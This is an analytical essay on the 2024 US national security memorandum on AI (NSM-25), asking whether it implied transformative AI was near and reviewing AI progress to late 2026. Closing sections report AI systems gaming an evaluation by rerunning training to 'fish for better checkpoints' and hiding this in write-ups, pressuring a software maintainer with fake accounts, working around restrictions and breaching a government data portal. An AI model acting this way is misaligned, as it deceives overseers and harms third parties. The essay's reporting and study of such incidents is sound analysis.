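Sullivan had also read *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems speed up AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. He sent it to many people and asked technologists how plausible it was. Some called it totally credible and others were more doubtful. He thought it deserved to be taken seriously, but said he had trouble with big abstractions such as recursive self-improvement and preferred to work on concrete risks. He argued that cyber attacks and job losses were already problems, and that dealing with them would better prepare the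 government for the extreme cases.

Labenz pointed out that this approach partly depends on having enough time. If an AI company set off very rapid self-improvement within two or three years, practice on smaller problems might not be finished. Sullivan replied that concrete work was the best preparation even if the world was heading for that scenario. He did not say how a government should choose between the two if it had the staff for only one.

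In the same interview, he described the memorandum without mentioning AGI. As he recalled, its message was that America led at the frontier of AI but was "behind the curve" in using the technology for national security and had to move faster.

Officials' own limited use of AI was part of that problem. Sullivan said he used AI tools much less while he was national security adviser than he did afterwards, and blamed a slow culture and legal obstacles, especially on classified systems. When Klein asked Buchanan whether White House staff had ever had Claude draft options for dealing with job losses, Buchanan said they had not, because of the difficulties of using AI in government. The people who set expectations for the rest of the government therefore relied heavily on meetings, briefings and demonstrations. Sullivan said demonstrations early in his time in office had impressed him, because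 seeing what a language model could do had more effect than hearing about it.

Sullivan returned to the problem of planning under uncertainty in January 2026. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that policymakers should make their hidden assumptions explicit and test their strategies against several futures. In the text republished by Kritik Bakış, they ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", excellent at some things and poor at others; whether rivals will be able to copy breakthroughs easily; and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

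The first question revises the range that Sullivan had described fifteen months earlier, in 2024. The fast end now explicitly includes superintelligence and AI that improves itself. The slow end now allows for incredible performance in mathematics or coding, whereas in 2024 he had spoken of a plateau that might already have begun.

Sullivan had said that the government must be ready for every scenario, and the essay also shows how demanding that is. He and Feldman accept that some policies that make sense in one world "may be counterproductive in another". If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, the United States might have to consider a second Manhattan Project, with extraordinary coordination and secrecy. If AI is bounded, spending without limit on the frontier is harder to justify than spreading the systems that already exist, and no government can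 fully do both.

They argue that investments in computing power, energy, skilled people, basic research and manufacturing are worth making in most of the eight worlds. NSM-25 had directed agencies to support several of these. The essay does not show that NSM-25's drafters reasoned this way in 2024, but it is the best explanation any of them has given of how a government could prepare for very powerful AI without first deciding whether it was coming.

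## Did the memorandum imply that transformative AI was near?

Every order in the public text of NSM-25 makes sense even if transformative AI is not near, though nearly all are also compatible with the belief that it is. The document can plausibly be read in three ways. On the *imminence reading*, the drafters expected transformative AI within a few years and wrote the orders accordingly. On the *hedging reading*, they wanted orders that would work whether AI progress accelerated or stalled. On the *adoption reading*, they wanted agencies to start using the AI that companies were already producing, and feared slow purchasing more than any future system.

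### Significant soon or transformative soon

The "near future" premise comes from the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) and concerns "significant implications" for national security and foreign policy. Those are much smaller effects than a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

The memorandum's precedents for AI, including radar, gave the American military an edge without transforming society. Radar had significant implications in 1940, when it helped Britain fight off the German air force, but it did not remake the world economy.

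Someone can expect AI to have significant implications soon without expecting transformative AI soon. The fact sheet's premise and the warnings about losing ground to competitors therefore can't by themselves support the claim that the memorandum implied transformative AI was near. The evidence that could support it is narrower, and most of it is in section 3.

### The case that they expected it within years

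The memorandum makes "system autonomy" a standing subject of safety testing, alongside cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The tests cover whether a model can act maliciously on its own or build other dangerous models, abilities that matter most if AI speeds up its own development or escapes human control. The government would have no reason to test for them if it saw AI only as better office software. Biden also told agencies to design computing centres for frontier AI, which take years to build, and to protect AI companies from foreign spies.

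Biden also took a political risk by declaring that bringing in foreign AI specialists was a national security priority less than two weeks before an election in which immigration was a major issue. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS called this a bold statement and took it as a sign of urgency, since training Americans for the same jobs takes much longer. Biden would have had less reason to hurry if he had expected AI to improve only gradually.

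The memorandum never mentions AGI. Those who think it implied that transformative AI was near can reasonably reply that the drafters needed the cooperation of agencies that were thinking about small improvements to existing procedures, and that forecasting AGI might have lost it. Ben Buchanan's later remark that the administration was laying a foundation for something due after it left office also fits their view.

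The purchasing timetable fits badly with an expectation that transformative AI was near. A working group had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to recommend changes to the rules for buying AI. The council that maintains federal purchasing rules then only had to "consider proposing" amendments, with no deadline. A drafter who expected transformative AI by the start of 2027 would have been allowing about a quarter of the remaining time to pass before the council received the recommendations.

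If the drafters had expected transformative AI within years, they might also have included a *capability trigger*, a rule that obliges the government to act once a model can do some specified thing. The closest provision in the public text covers models found to be capable of significantly harming public safety. It has the AI Safety Institute pass the finding and any advice to the developer, but does not require anyone to convene the National Security Council or tighten security around the model's weights.

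The memorandum also has no crisis plan. Such a plan might have named the official in charge if a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could automate cyberattacks, or if a company reported that its models were now doing most of its research.

The memorandum also did not mention the option of nationalising frontier AI, though people were already discussing it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. In November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed NSM-25, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

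Later reports show what such a plan would have had to cover. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites the commission's recommendation, discusses who would own the project, who would pay for it and how to keep spies out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development.

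Biden could have used the memorandum to order a study of these questions, though not to nationalise an AI company. Instead, he told several departments and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to invest in AI, and to assess whether they needed new ones. The memorandum also made it national policy to promote competition among American AI developers, which is close to the opposite of a single government project. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote, "This isn't the Manhattan Project." His reason was that several private companies were pushing the frontier, governing themselves and selling mostly to other private companies.

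These omissions count against reading the memorandum as implying that transformative AI was near, but not conclusively. A trigger or a crisis plan might be in the classified annex, and a drafter could expect transformative AI soon and still think private companies should build it.

### The case that they were hedging

The text most directly supports the hedging reading. The memorandum acknowledges that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, defines a frontier model in relative terms, allows for "future paradigms" and calls for rules that can adapt.

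The memorandum also allowed for uncertainty about where AI was heading. The AI Safety Institute's yearly report to the president and the Energy Department's report on nuclear risk each had to assess whether the agency's testing methods were adequate. Officials who were confident about AI's direction would have had less need to keep asking whether they could measure it. The memorandum told the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to keep talking to AI companies and investors about "emerging capabilities", which made sense given that uncertainty.

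Jake Sullivan's speech on the day of the signing also supports this reading. He described both exponential growth and a plateau, and said the government had to be ready for either.

But the memorandum prepared more for continued progress than for a plateau. A government that took a plateau seriously would have put some effort into work that is useful mainly if frontier models stop improving, such as small models that run on drones. Sam Bresnick of CSET noted that these do not feature in the memorandum. Most of its infrastructure orders favour larger models and more computing power.

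The memorandum's public orders would work well if AI progressed somewhat faster or slower than it had in 2024, but they provide little for a long stall or for a sudden jump to AI that does its own research. They include no trigger or crisis plan for the fastest scenarios.

A more thorough hedge would have described the possible futures and what to do in each, listed signs that progress was speeding up or slowing down, and made one official responsible for watching for them. Sullivan did part of this in 2026, when he and a co-author worked through eight possible worlds, but the public text of NSM-25 has nothing like it. The reports on test results could have served as a warning, but there was no official forecast that anyone had to update with them.

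### The case that they wanted agencies to use AI

The administration's stated aim and the memorandum's deadlines both support the adoption reading. According to *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* (Miller and Lennett, 2024), the administration said the purpose was to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security. The two shortest deadlines, 30 and 45 days, were for groups working on purchasing and on consistent policies across agencies, while the deadlines for testing for dangerous capabilities were 120 days or more.

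Aram Gavoor, a law professor who attended Sullivan's speech, called procurement "the sleeper in all of this" on a podcast the next day, *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration’s AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024). He used an example from the speech, in which a guided missile's body may stay the same for years but its software might need monthly updates to keep up with an enemy's electronic warfare. A purchasing system designed for the body is too slow for buying the software. Gavoor also noticed apprehension, "if not some level of fear", about advanced AI among federal officials, and thought the memorandum worked partly as permission to go ahead.

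Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote that the American lead did not amount to much if American labs were only 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones while the Pentagon was 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI. If the Chinese military needed two years to adopt its own companies' models, it would be using AI about four years behind the frontier, and could still be ahead of the Pentagon. Someone who accepted Scharre's figures would want faster purchasing regardless of their views on AGI.

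Buchanan's interview with ChinaTalk in late 2025 supports the same reading. He said he would "never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence", though he also would not advise a nation to give up its lead in AI.

The adoption reading explains section 4 well but section 3 badly, because testing whether a model can automate the development of other models does not help agencies adopt AI. The drafters also wanted agencies to adopt more than existing technology. Gavoor thought they were pushing agencies towards frontier models that were not yet public, because an older version of GPT would already be inferior by the time an agency had made it secure enough to use. Planning for this kind of adoption required officials to assume that better models would keep coming, but not that any of them would be transformative.

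A pure adoption plan would have had targets, such as a date by which every analyst should have access to a frontier model on a classified network. It would also have had a budget, or at least a cost estimate. Gavoor's host, Kevin Frazier, thought the memorandum failed to convey how much money frontier AI would take, which he put in the trillions of dollars. The drafters could not commit money that Congress had not provided, but they could have estimated how much agencies would need. CSIS pointed out that the obstacles the memorandum identified, such as hiring and contracting, had long been known, and that agencies had struggled to remove them before.

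Together, the hedging and adoption readings explain the public orders better than either does alone. Hedging explains most of the testing and the flexible definitions, and adoption explains most of section 4.

### Why orders reveal little about forecasts

A small calculation shows why people who disagreed about AI could have signed the same document. Suppose that preparing for very powerful AI costs 1 unit, and that being caught unprepared costs 20. If an official puts the probability that such AI arrives at *p*, the expected cost of doing nothing is 20 × *p*. Preparing is cheaper when

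20 × *p* > 1, or *p* > 5%.

| Official's probability | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cost of preparing | Signs the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| 90% | 18 | 1 | Yes |

The official who puts the probability at 6% thinks powerful AI will almost certainly not arrive in the period in question, while the one who puts it at 90% thinks it almost certainly will. We can infer from their signatures only that both put the probability above 5%.

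The numbers are invented and the calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Powerful AI either arrives or does not, with nothing in between.
- Preparation prevents the whole loss, and has no other benefits.
- Everyone agrees on the two costs, and nobody gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome.
- Officials have to decide now and can't wait for better evidence.
- Preparing does not change the probability that powerful AI arrives.

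The threshold depends on the assumptions. If preparation prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%. If it brings other benefits worth 0.8, its net cost falls to 0.2 and the threshold to 1%. The lower figure is probably more accurate for orders such as faster purchasing, which are useful even if AI improves slowly. The last assumption is doubtful, because faster permits for data centres might bring powerful AI closer. If officials can safely wait a year, they need to act now only if powerful AI might arrive before preparations begun then would be ready. Orders that take years to carry out, such as building a computing centre, are therefore the hardest to put off.

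By the same arithmetic, other orders would have been more revealing. Suppose that taking over the leading AI companies has a downside of 15 and prevents the whole loss of 20. It is worthwhile only if the probability is above 75%, so a president who ordered it would be showing confidence. The lack of such an order shows very little, because officials who put the probability at 10% or at 70% would all decide against it.

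A crisis plan is different because it takes so little effort to write. If that effort is set at 0.1, a plan is worth writing whenever the probability of rapid progress is above 0.5%. Sullivan plainly thought rapid progress was more likely than that, so a low forecast is an unlikely explanation for the missing plan. Officials may have put one in the annex, relied on existing plans for cyber attacks and other emergencies, or not got round to writing one.

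A reader can also use the memorandum's orders to estimate what its drafters believed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they expected transformative AI soon. Suppose also that drafters who expected it would order the test for AI-built AI 95% of the time, and that others would do so 80% of the time, since AI companies were already testing for something similar. The order then raises the estimate only to about 34%. A public crisis plan would be stronger evidence. If drafters who expected transformative AI soon would publish one 40% of the time and others only 5%, finding a plan would raise the estimate from 30% to about 77%, and finding none would lower it to about 21%. All these inputs are guesses, and someone who thinks governments never publish such plans would hardly lower their estimate on finding none.

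### How analysts read it

Most analysts who wrote about the memorandum discussed competition, adoption or safeguards, and said little about how close transformative AI might be.

CSIS did call the memorandum a strategy "towards a transformative technology", but in the general sense in which nuclear weapons and space flight were transformative, and it gave no date. It also discussed the controls on chip exports to China that Biden had imposed in 2022. The administration had publicly justified them by citing Chinese military uses of AI, including for weapons of mass destruction. CSIS thought the memorandum made clear a larger and mostly unstated reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. If so, the administration had believed for at least two years that frontier AI mattered a great deal, but we can't infer from this how soon it expected AI to become transformative.

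CSET's researchers mostly favoured something like the adoption reading. Asked about the memorandum's near-term and longer-term implications, Owen Daniels said he expected it to push agencies in the near term to look for innovative uses of AI and to reform purchasing. For the longer term, he discussed signalling to allies and rivals that the United States would develop military AI responsibly. He did not discuss how capable AI might become. Emelia Probasco complained that the process for licensing generative AI was still too slow, and that too few service members had seen what it could do for them.

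Caleb Withers of CNAS came closest to reading the memorandum as implying that transformative AI was near. He wrote that the drafters had recognised it would be "reckless to fail to prepare for dramatic advancements", even in areas where current models had been underwhelming. Models in 2024 struggled to stay "on track" through long tasks, and he thought that overcoming this weakness could be transformative for hacking, weapons research and military technology generally. But he was arguing for preparation, and did not claim that the drafters expected the weakness to disappear by a certain year. Chilukuri, also at CNAS, said that carrying out the memorandum would take a push from the top "over many years".

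Zach Shaw, in an analysis the Institute for Law & AI published as his own opinion, wrote that few technologies in the past 75 years had received similar attention from the top of government. He took the memorandum's main concern to be great-power competition, which he described as a struggle for technological supremacy. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Daniel Castro (2024) similarly thought the memorandum showed that the administration took the risk of losing the AI race seriously. Neither reading implies a short timeline, because a race can matter for decades without either side getting near AGI.

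Ten experts marked up the memorandum for *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council. Their main concerns were vague definitions, weak accountability, narrow prohibitions and too much reliance on AI. Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, counted 45 uses of the word "safety" but told Just Security that the memorandum's underlying purpose was to prepare bureaucracies to build AI into military, intelligence and police work.

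Analysts tend to write about their own specialities, so a civil liberties lawyer would probably have discussed surveillance whatever the text implied about AGI. But even *White House Issues First National Security Memo on AI*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned with extreme risks, began its summary with AI leadership and foreign espionage. If the public text had clearly signalled that transformative AI was close, one of these analysts would probably have said so.

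### Did it take AGI seriously enough?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, called the memorandum a critical step but "just the start of the urgent action needed". In the *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), the institute's policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry asked for compulsory safety requirements in place of voluntary commitments and warned against a purely competitive approach. He did not mention AGI, and his argument also applies to less powerful systems.

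In March 2025, after Ezra Klein interviewed Buchanan, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* argued that the government clearly did not know this. The commenter wrote that officials who really believed AGI was coming would have wanted to nationalise the AI companies or ban their work, and would not still have been wondering what to do. The commenter doubted that AGI was near, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 was "risk enough" for decisive action.

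The commenter and the drafters may have disagreed more about the stakes than about the probability. Suppose the loss from being unprepared is 1,000 units instead of 20, because it might include human extinction. Then a takeover of the AI companies that does 15 units of harm and prevents the entire loss is worthwhile at any probability above 1.5%. Someone who accepts those numbers will find voluntary testing absurdly weak. An official who expects a smaller loss, or who doubts that a takeover would make anyone safer, could share the 10% estimate and still sign NSM-25. So the mild orders don't prove that the drafters dismissed AGI.

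In the interview excerpt quoted in that discussion, Buchanan defended the administration by saying it had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute, that would help the next team succeed. Another commenter objected to the question because "the government" is too large and incoherent to know or not know something so complicated. This seems true of NSM-25, which had many authors and had to satisfy many agencies.

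Other people thought that talk of imminent AGI already had too much influence. A reply to Aschenbrenner on Lawfare argued that the limits of deep learning gave many reasons to doubt his predictions, and noted that he was raising money for an investment fund based on them. The reply was not about NSM-25, but a drafter who wanted to mention AGI would have had to answer similar scepticism. Gavoor praised the memorandum for restraint. He thought its drafters wanted to prevent agencies from invoking AI to get money for poorly planned projects, as they had done with counterterrorism after 2001.

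### What other records could add

The memorandum's public text fits almost any forecast between two extremes. It is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that AI had already peaked, because some of its orders invest in larger systems for years ahead. It also doesn't fit well with a confident, government-wide expectation of transformative AI within a year or so, because many of its deadlines would then have been useless.

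The classified annex could clarify whether the government thought transformative AI was near, but perhaps only for AI built by rivals, the annex's main subject. Gavoor, who had not seen it, understood that it related to export controls. An intelligence estimate with a date or a probability would help most, for instance of when China might field AI that could automate cyber attacks. A capability level that would trigger action, or a crisis plan, would also help. If the annex has none of these, it becomes harder to argue that the memorandum implied transformative AI was near.

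Drafting records would probably be more useful. The sentence saying that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" went through an interagency process, and earlier drafts would show whether it was originally stronger. If White House staff wrote "will" and the Defense Department changed it to "may", the published sentence reflects what the agencies could agree on rather than what Buchanan, Collins or Sullivan expected. Written comments on the test for automated AI development would show whether anyone had argued that it was urgent, or whether the drafters had just copied it from the companies' policies. Briefing papers for Biden might show whether anyone gave him a timeline.

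## How well had its account of AI progress held up by late 2026?

By December 2026, just over two years after the signing, enough had happened to check NSM-25's claims about AI progress. Some of them could not have turned out false. The White House text says that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" and "could transform the national security mission". AI did become more powerful, but both statements describe only possibilities and would still be true if progress had stopped in 2025.

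Events could confirm the memorandum's warning that AI systems "could pose significant safety, security, and trustworthiness risks", but even many years without incident could not refute it. Counting such warnings as successful predictions would reward hedging, so a fairer test is whether the memorandum had testers looking for the right dangers.

That leaves a handful of statements that events could have contradicted.

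| Statement | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| The drivers of progress "show little sign of abating" | A clear slowdown in spending, chips, algorithms or data soon after 2024 |
| "The AI frontier is moving quickly" | Little difference between the best models of 2024 and 2026 |
| "The increasing generality of AI" | Gains in only one or two kinds of task |
| AI development "depends heavily on computational resources" | Leading developers cutting back on chips without falling behind |
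| The United States has "a head start", and competitors are "working hard to catch up" | Rivals drawing level or dropping out |

The sentence about the drivers describes 2024, but the memorandum used it to support an expectation about the following years, so it is reasonable to judge it by what happened then. The claim that AI is "likely to affect almost all domains" of national security could also prove false, but it has no date, and outsiders see too little of what agencies do to judge it after two years.

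### Whether the drivers abated

The table below sets the growth rates that researchers had estimated around the time of the signing beside Epoch AI's 2026 figures.

| Driver | Growth per year, 2024 estimates | Growth per year, 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.38 times | 1.49 times |
| Algorithms | 1.8 to 5.3 times | about 10 times, with a range of 2 to 50 |

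None of the rates fell. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in chip performance gives growth in actual compute of about 3.3 times a year on the older figures and 5.2 times on the newer ones, or about 11 and 27 times over two years. The spending and chip figures are multi-year trends, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely show in them. The estimate for algorithms is one researcher's guess, and its range is too wide to show whether algorithmic progress sped up.

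Growth in training data is harder to check because leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. The source of that growth may also have changed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, list making data sets among the jobs AI can already do, and describe a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither requires more text from the web, the supply people worried about in 2024.

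Investment grew most visibly. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Tom's Hardware put their plans for 2026 at $725 billion, 77% more. Only part of that money trains frontier models, since the same data centres serve all kinds of customers. But companies would be unlikely to spend so much if computing power had stopped mattering, so the memorandum's claim that AI development depends on it also holds. Customers were paying for some of this spending. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

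These growth rates can't all last. If the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5 times a year while total capital spending grows 1.77 times, the run's share of that spending roughly doubles every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 100% in under seven years. The memorandum's sentence was right for the two years after the signing but would be a poor basis for a forecast to 2035.

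### A fifth driver

Reasoning models were still new when Biden signed the memorandum, but they soon became standard. They perform better when given more computing power for each answer, a factor missing from the memorandum's list of drivers of AI progress.

The invention of reasoning models can count as an algorithmic improvement. But once a model can reason, its user can get better results by paying for more reasoning, without any new algorithm, chip, data or training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in October 2026, has three reasoning levels. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tried the same drawing task at each level.

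Developers now spend heavily on running models as well as training them. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The memorandum mentions industry's willingness to invest in research and development, which is broad enough to cover such spending, but its list of what drives AI progress does not suggest that a finished model could keep producing better results as more is spent on running it.

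It is therefore more useful to treat the computation a model uses when answering as a fifth driver. This matters for the memorandum's safety tests, because testers who give a model little computation may miss what it could do for a user who gives it more. It also slightly weakens the case for treating a model's weights as all a thief needs, since getting the best out of them would take a great many chips.

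### Speed, generality and worn-out benchmarks

The memorandum was right that AI was advancing quickly and, if anything, understated the pace. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

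AI models moved from answering exam questions to doing research in mathematics, one of the subjects for which the memorandum had ordered new benchmarks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line.

AI also became more general, though unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of research task, checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capability.

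Fast progress has made the memorandum's definition of a "frontier AI model" harder to apply, because the definition relies on widely accepted public benchmarks. In March, ARC-AGI-3 could not distinguish between the leading models because they all scored close to zero. By November one model had a perfect score on one set-up, and once others match it, the test will again fail to distinguish between them. A new benchmark may therefore be informative for less than a year, while the memorandum's longest deadline for officials was 540 days.

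Another difficulty is that the same model scored both 70.3% and 100%, and an official applying the definition would have had no rule for choosing between the two scores.

The choice of benchmark matters just as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. Using 17 benchmarks, it finds that open models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because developers tune their models to the public tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. Either way, a definition that favours public benchmarks will tend to place some models nearer the frontier than they are.

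SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rescaled scores to account for ageing benchmarks, so that the best result in each era counts as 100. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 were almost level in December 2024, at 95.5 and 94.1. The scale suits a relative concept like "frontier" but, like the memorandum's definition, it leaves out absolute ability.

The problem extends beyond public tests. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities, reached a similar conclusion about AI that does AI research. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

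### The dangers it told testers to look for

The evidence is strongest for cyber attacks. In October 2024 the best model in the American tests had solved about a third of a set of public hacking exercises. Two years later, Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on the browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive them, so an attacker who reads a fix has a short time to work out the flaw and exploit it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download this model, so its developer can't withdraw it.

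Criminals were also using such tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, though it found that the attacks were faster and cheaper, not new in kind. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and saw no immediate threat to the public. By then models could clearly "aid" and "accelerate" hacking, a possibility raised in the memorandum.

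The public evidence is weaker for biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. These precautions support the memorandum's decision to order tests, but they don't establish that AI had made an attack much easier.

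### AI that does AI research

The memorandum's test for models that build other dangerous models looked speculative in 2024, when Claude could not manage a six-hour machine learning task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic had used similar wording just before the signing of NSM-25, when it set a warning level at full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, but a system that needs human direction falls short of that level.

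A follow-up from OpenAI in November measured the tasks that its researchers hand to agents. As The Rundown AI recounts, the agents' success rate without human help changed as follows:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. People also still intervened often. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that agents had worked on for four to eight hours. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about agents' judgement, and said that people had come up with the ideas they sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights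 about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Epoch AI's test, published in October, points the other way. Owen and Bye gave each of two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

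On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working, Fable 5 described this as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model's write-up was candid about it. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, came closer but still didn't match it, so the models were limited by their ability to carry out good ideas as well as to come up with them.

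OpenAI's result and Epoch's conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI scored pieces of research and Epoch scored a whole project. Suppose a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and one failure ruins it. The chance of finishing is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. If a person repairs each failure, the project gets finished and the agent has still saved a lot of time. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so 2% is too low, but the contrast between working alone and working with help remains. Epoch's test also has limits. It used a single human technique as its standard, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models before the results came out. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" but conclude that AI was far from automating the work.

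A pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how much two AI models speed up research when people are in charge. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or an older Claude model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

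According to The Rundown AI, METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate.

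These developments fall short of a machine that improves itself unaided, but they go well beyond anything the drafters could have cited in October 2024. The decision to have testers watch for self-improvement looks like the best judgement in the memorandum's list of dangers.

### The American lead

The memorandum said the United States had a head start and its competitors were working hard to catch up. Both claims were still true in December 2026, but the lead was short.

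*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

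The gap is somewhat longer by other measures. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and in October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. At the time of the memorandum, Paul Scharre of CNAS discussed an 18-to-24-month lead over Chinese laboratories as though it were modest.

The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies keep some of their models closed, and, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. American companies' actual lead could be longer or shorter than the public scores suggest.

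Sullivan's warning in his speech that "our lead is not guaranteed" holds up well, but the memorandum's plan for keeping that lead holds up less well. The plan put much of its effort into stopping foreign spies from stealing models, but stealing the best American model gains only a few months over downloading the best Chinese one for free. Protecting American models cannot keep powerful AI out of other people's hands for long, though it still makes sense if those months matter in a war or if stolen research reveals how to build the next model.

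The definition of "frontier" has the same problem. According to Willison, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index at launch, against 58 for the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi was therefore near the cutting edge by any ordinary reading, but voluntary testing before release, arranged between American officials and mostly American companies, was never likely to cover it.

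### What the memorandum hardly foresaw

The memorandum treats testing as the way to discover danger. In 2026 some of the danger came from the tests.

In July the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested models jointly with its American counterpart in 2024, ran an exercise with internet access enabled and without safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

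OpenAI had more cases, and by mid-October it had published 19 of them, most from May or June. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of this until September. Another case, involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was serious enough that METR independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

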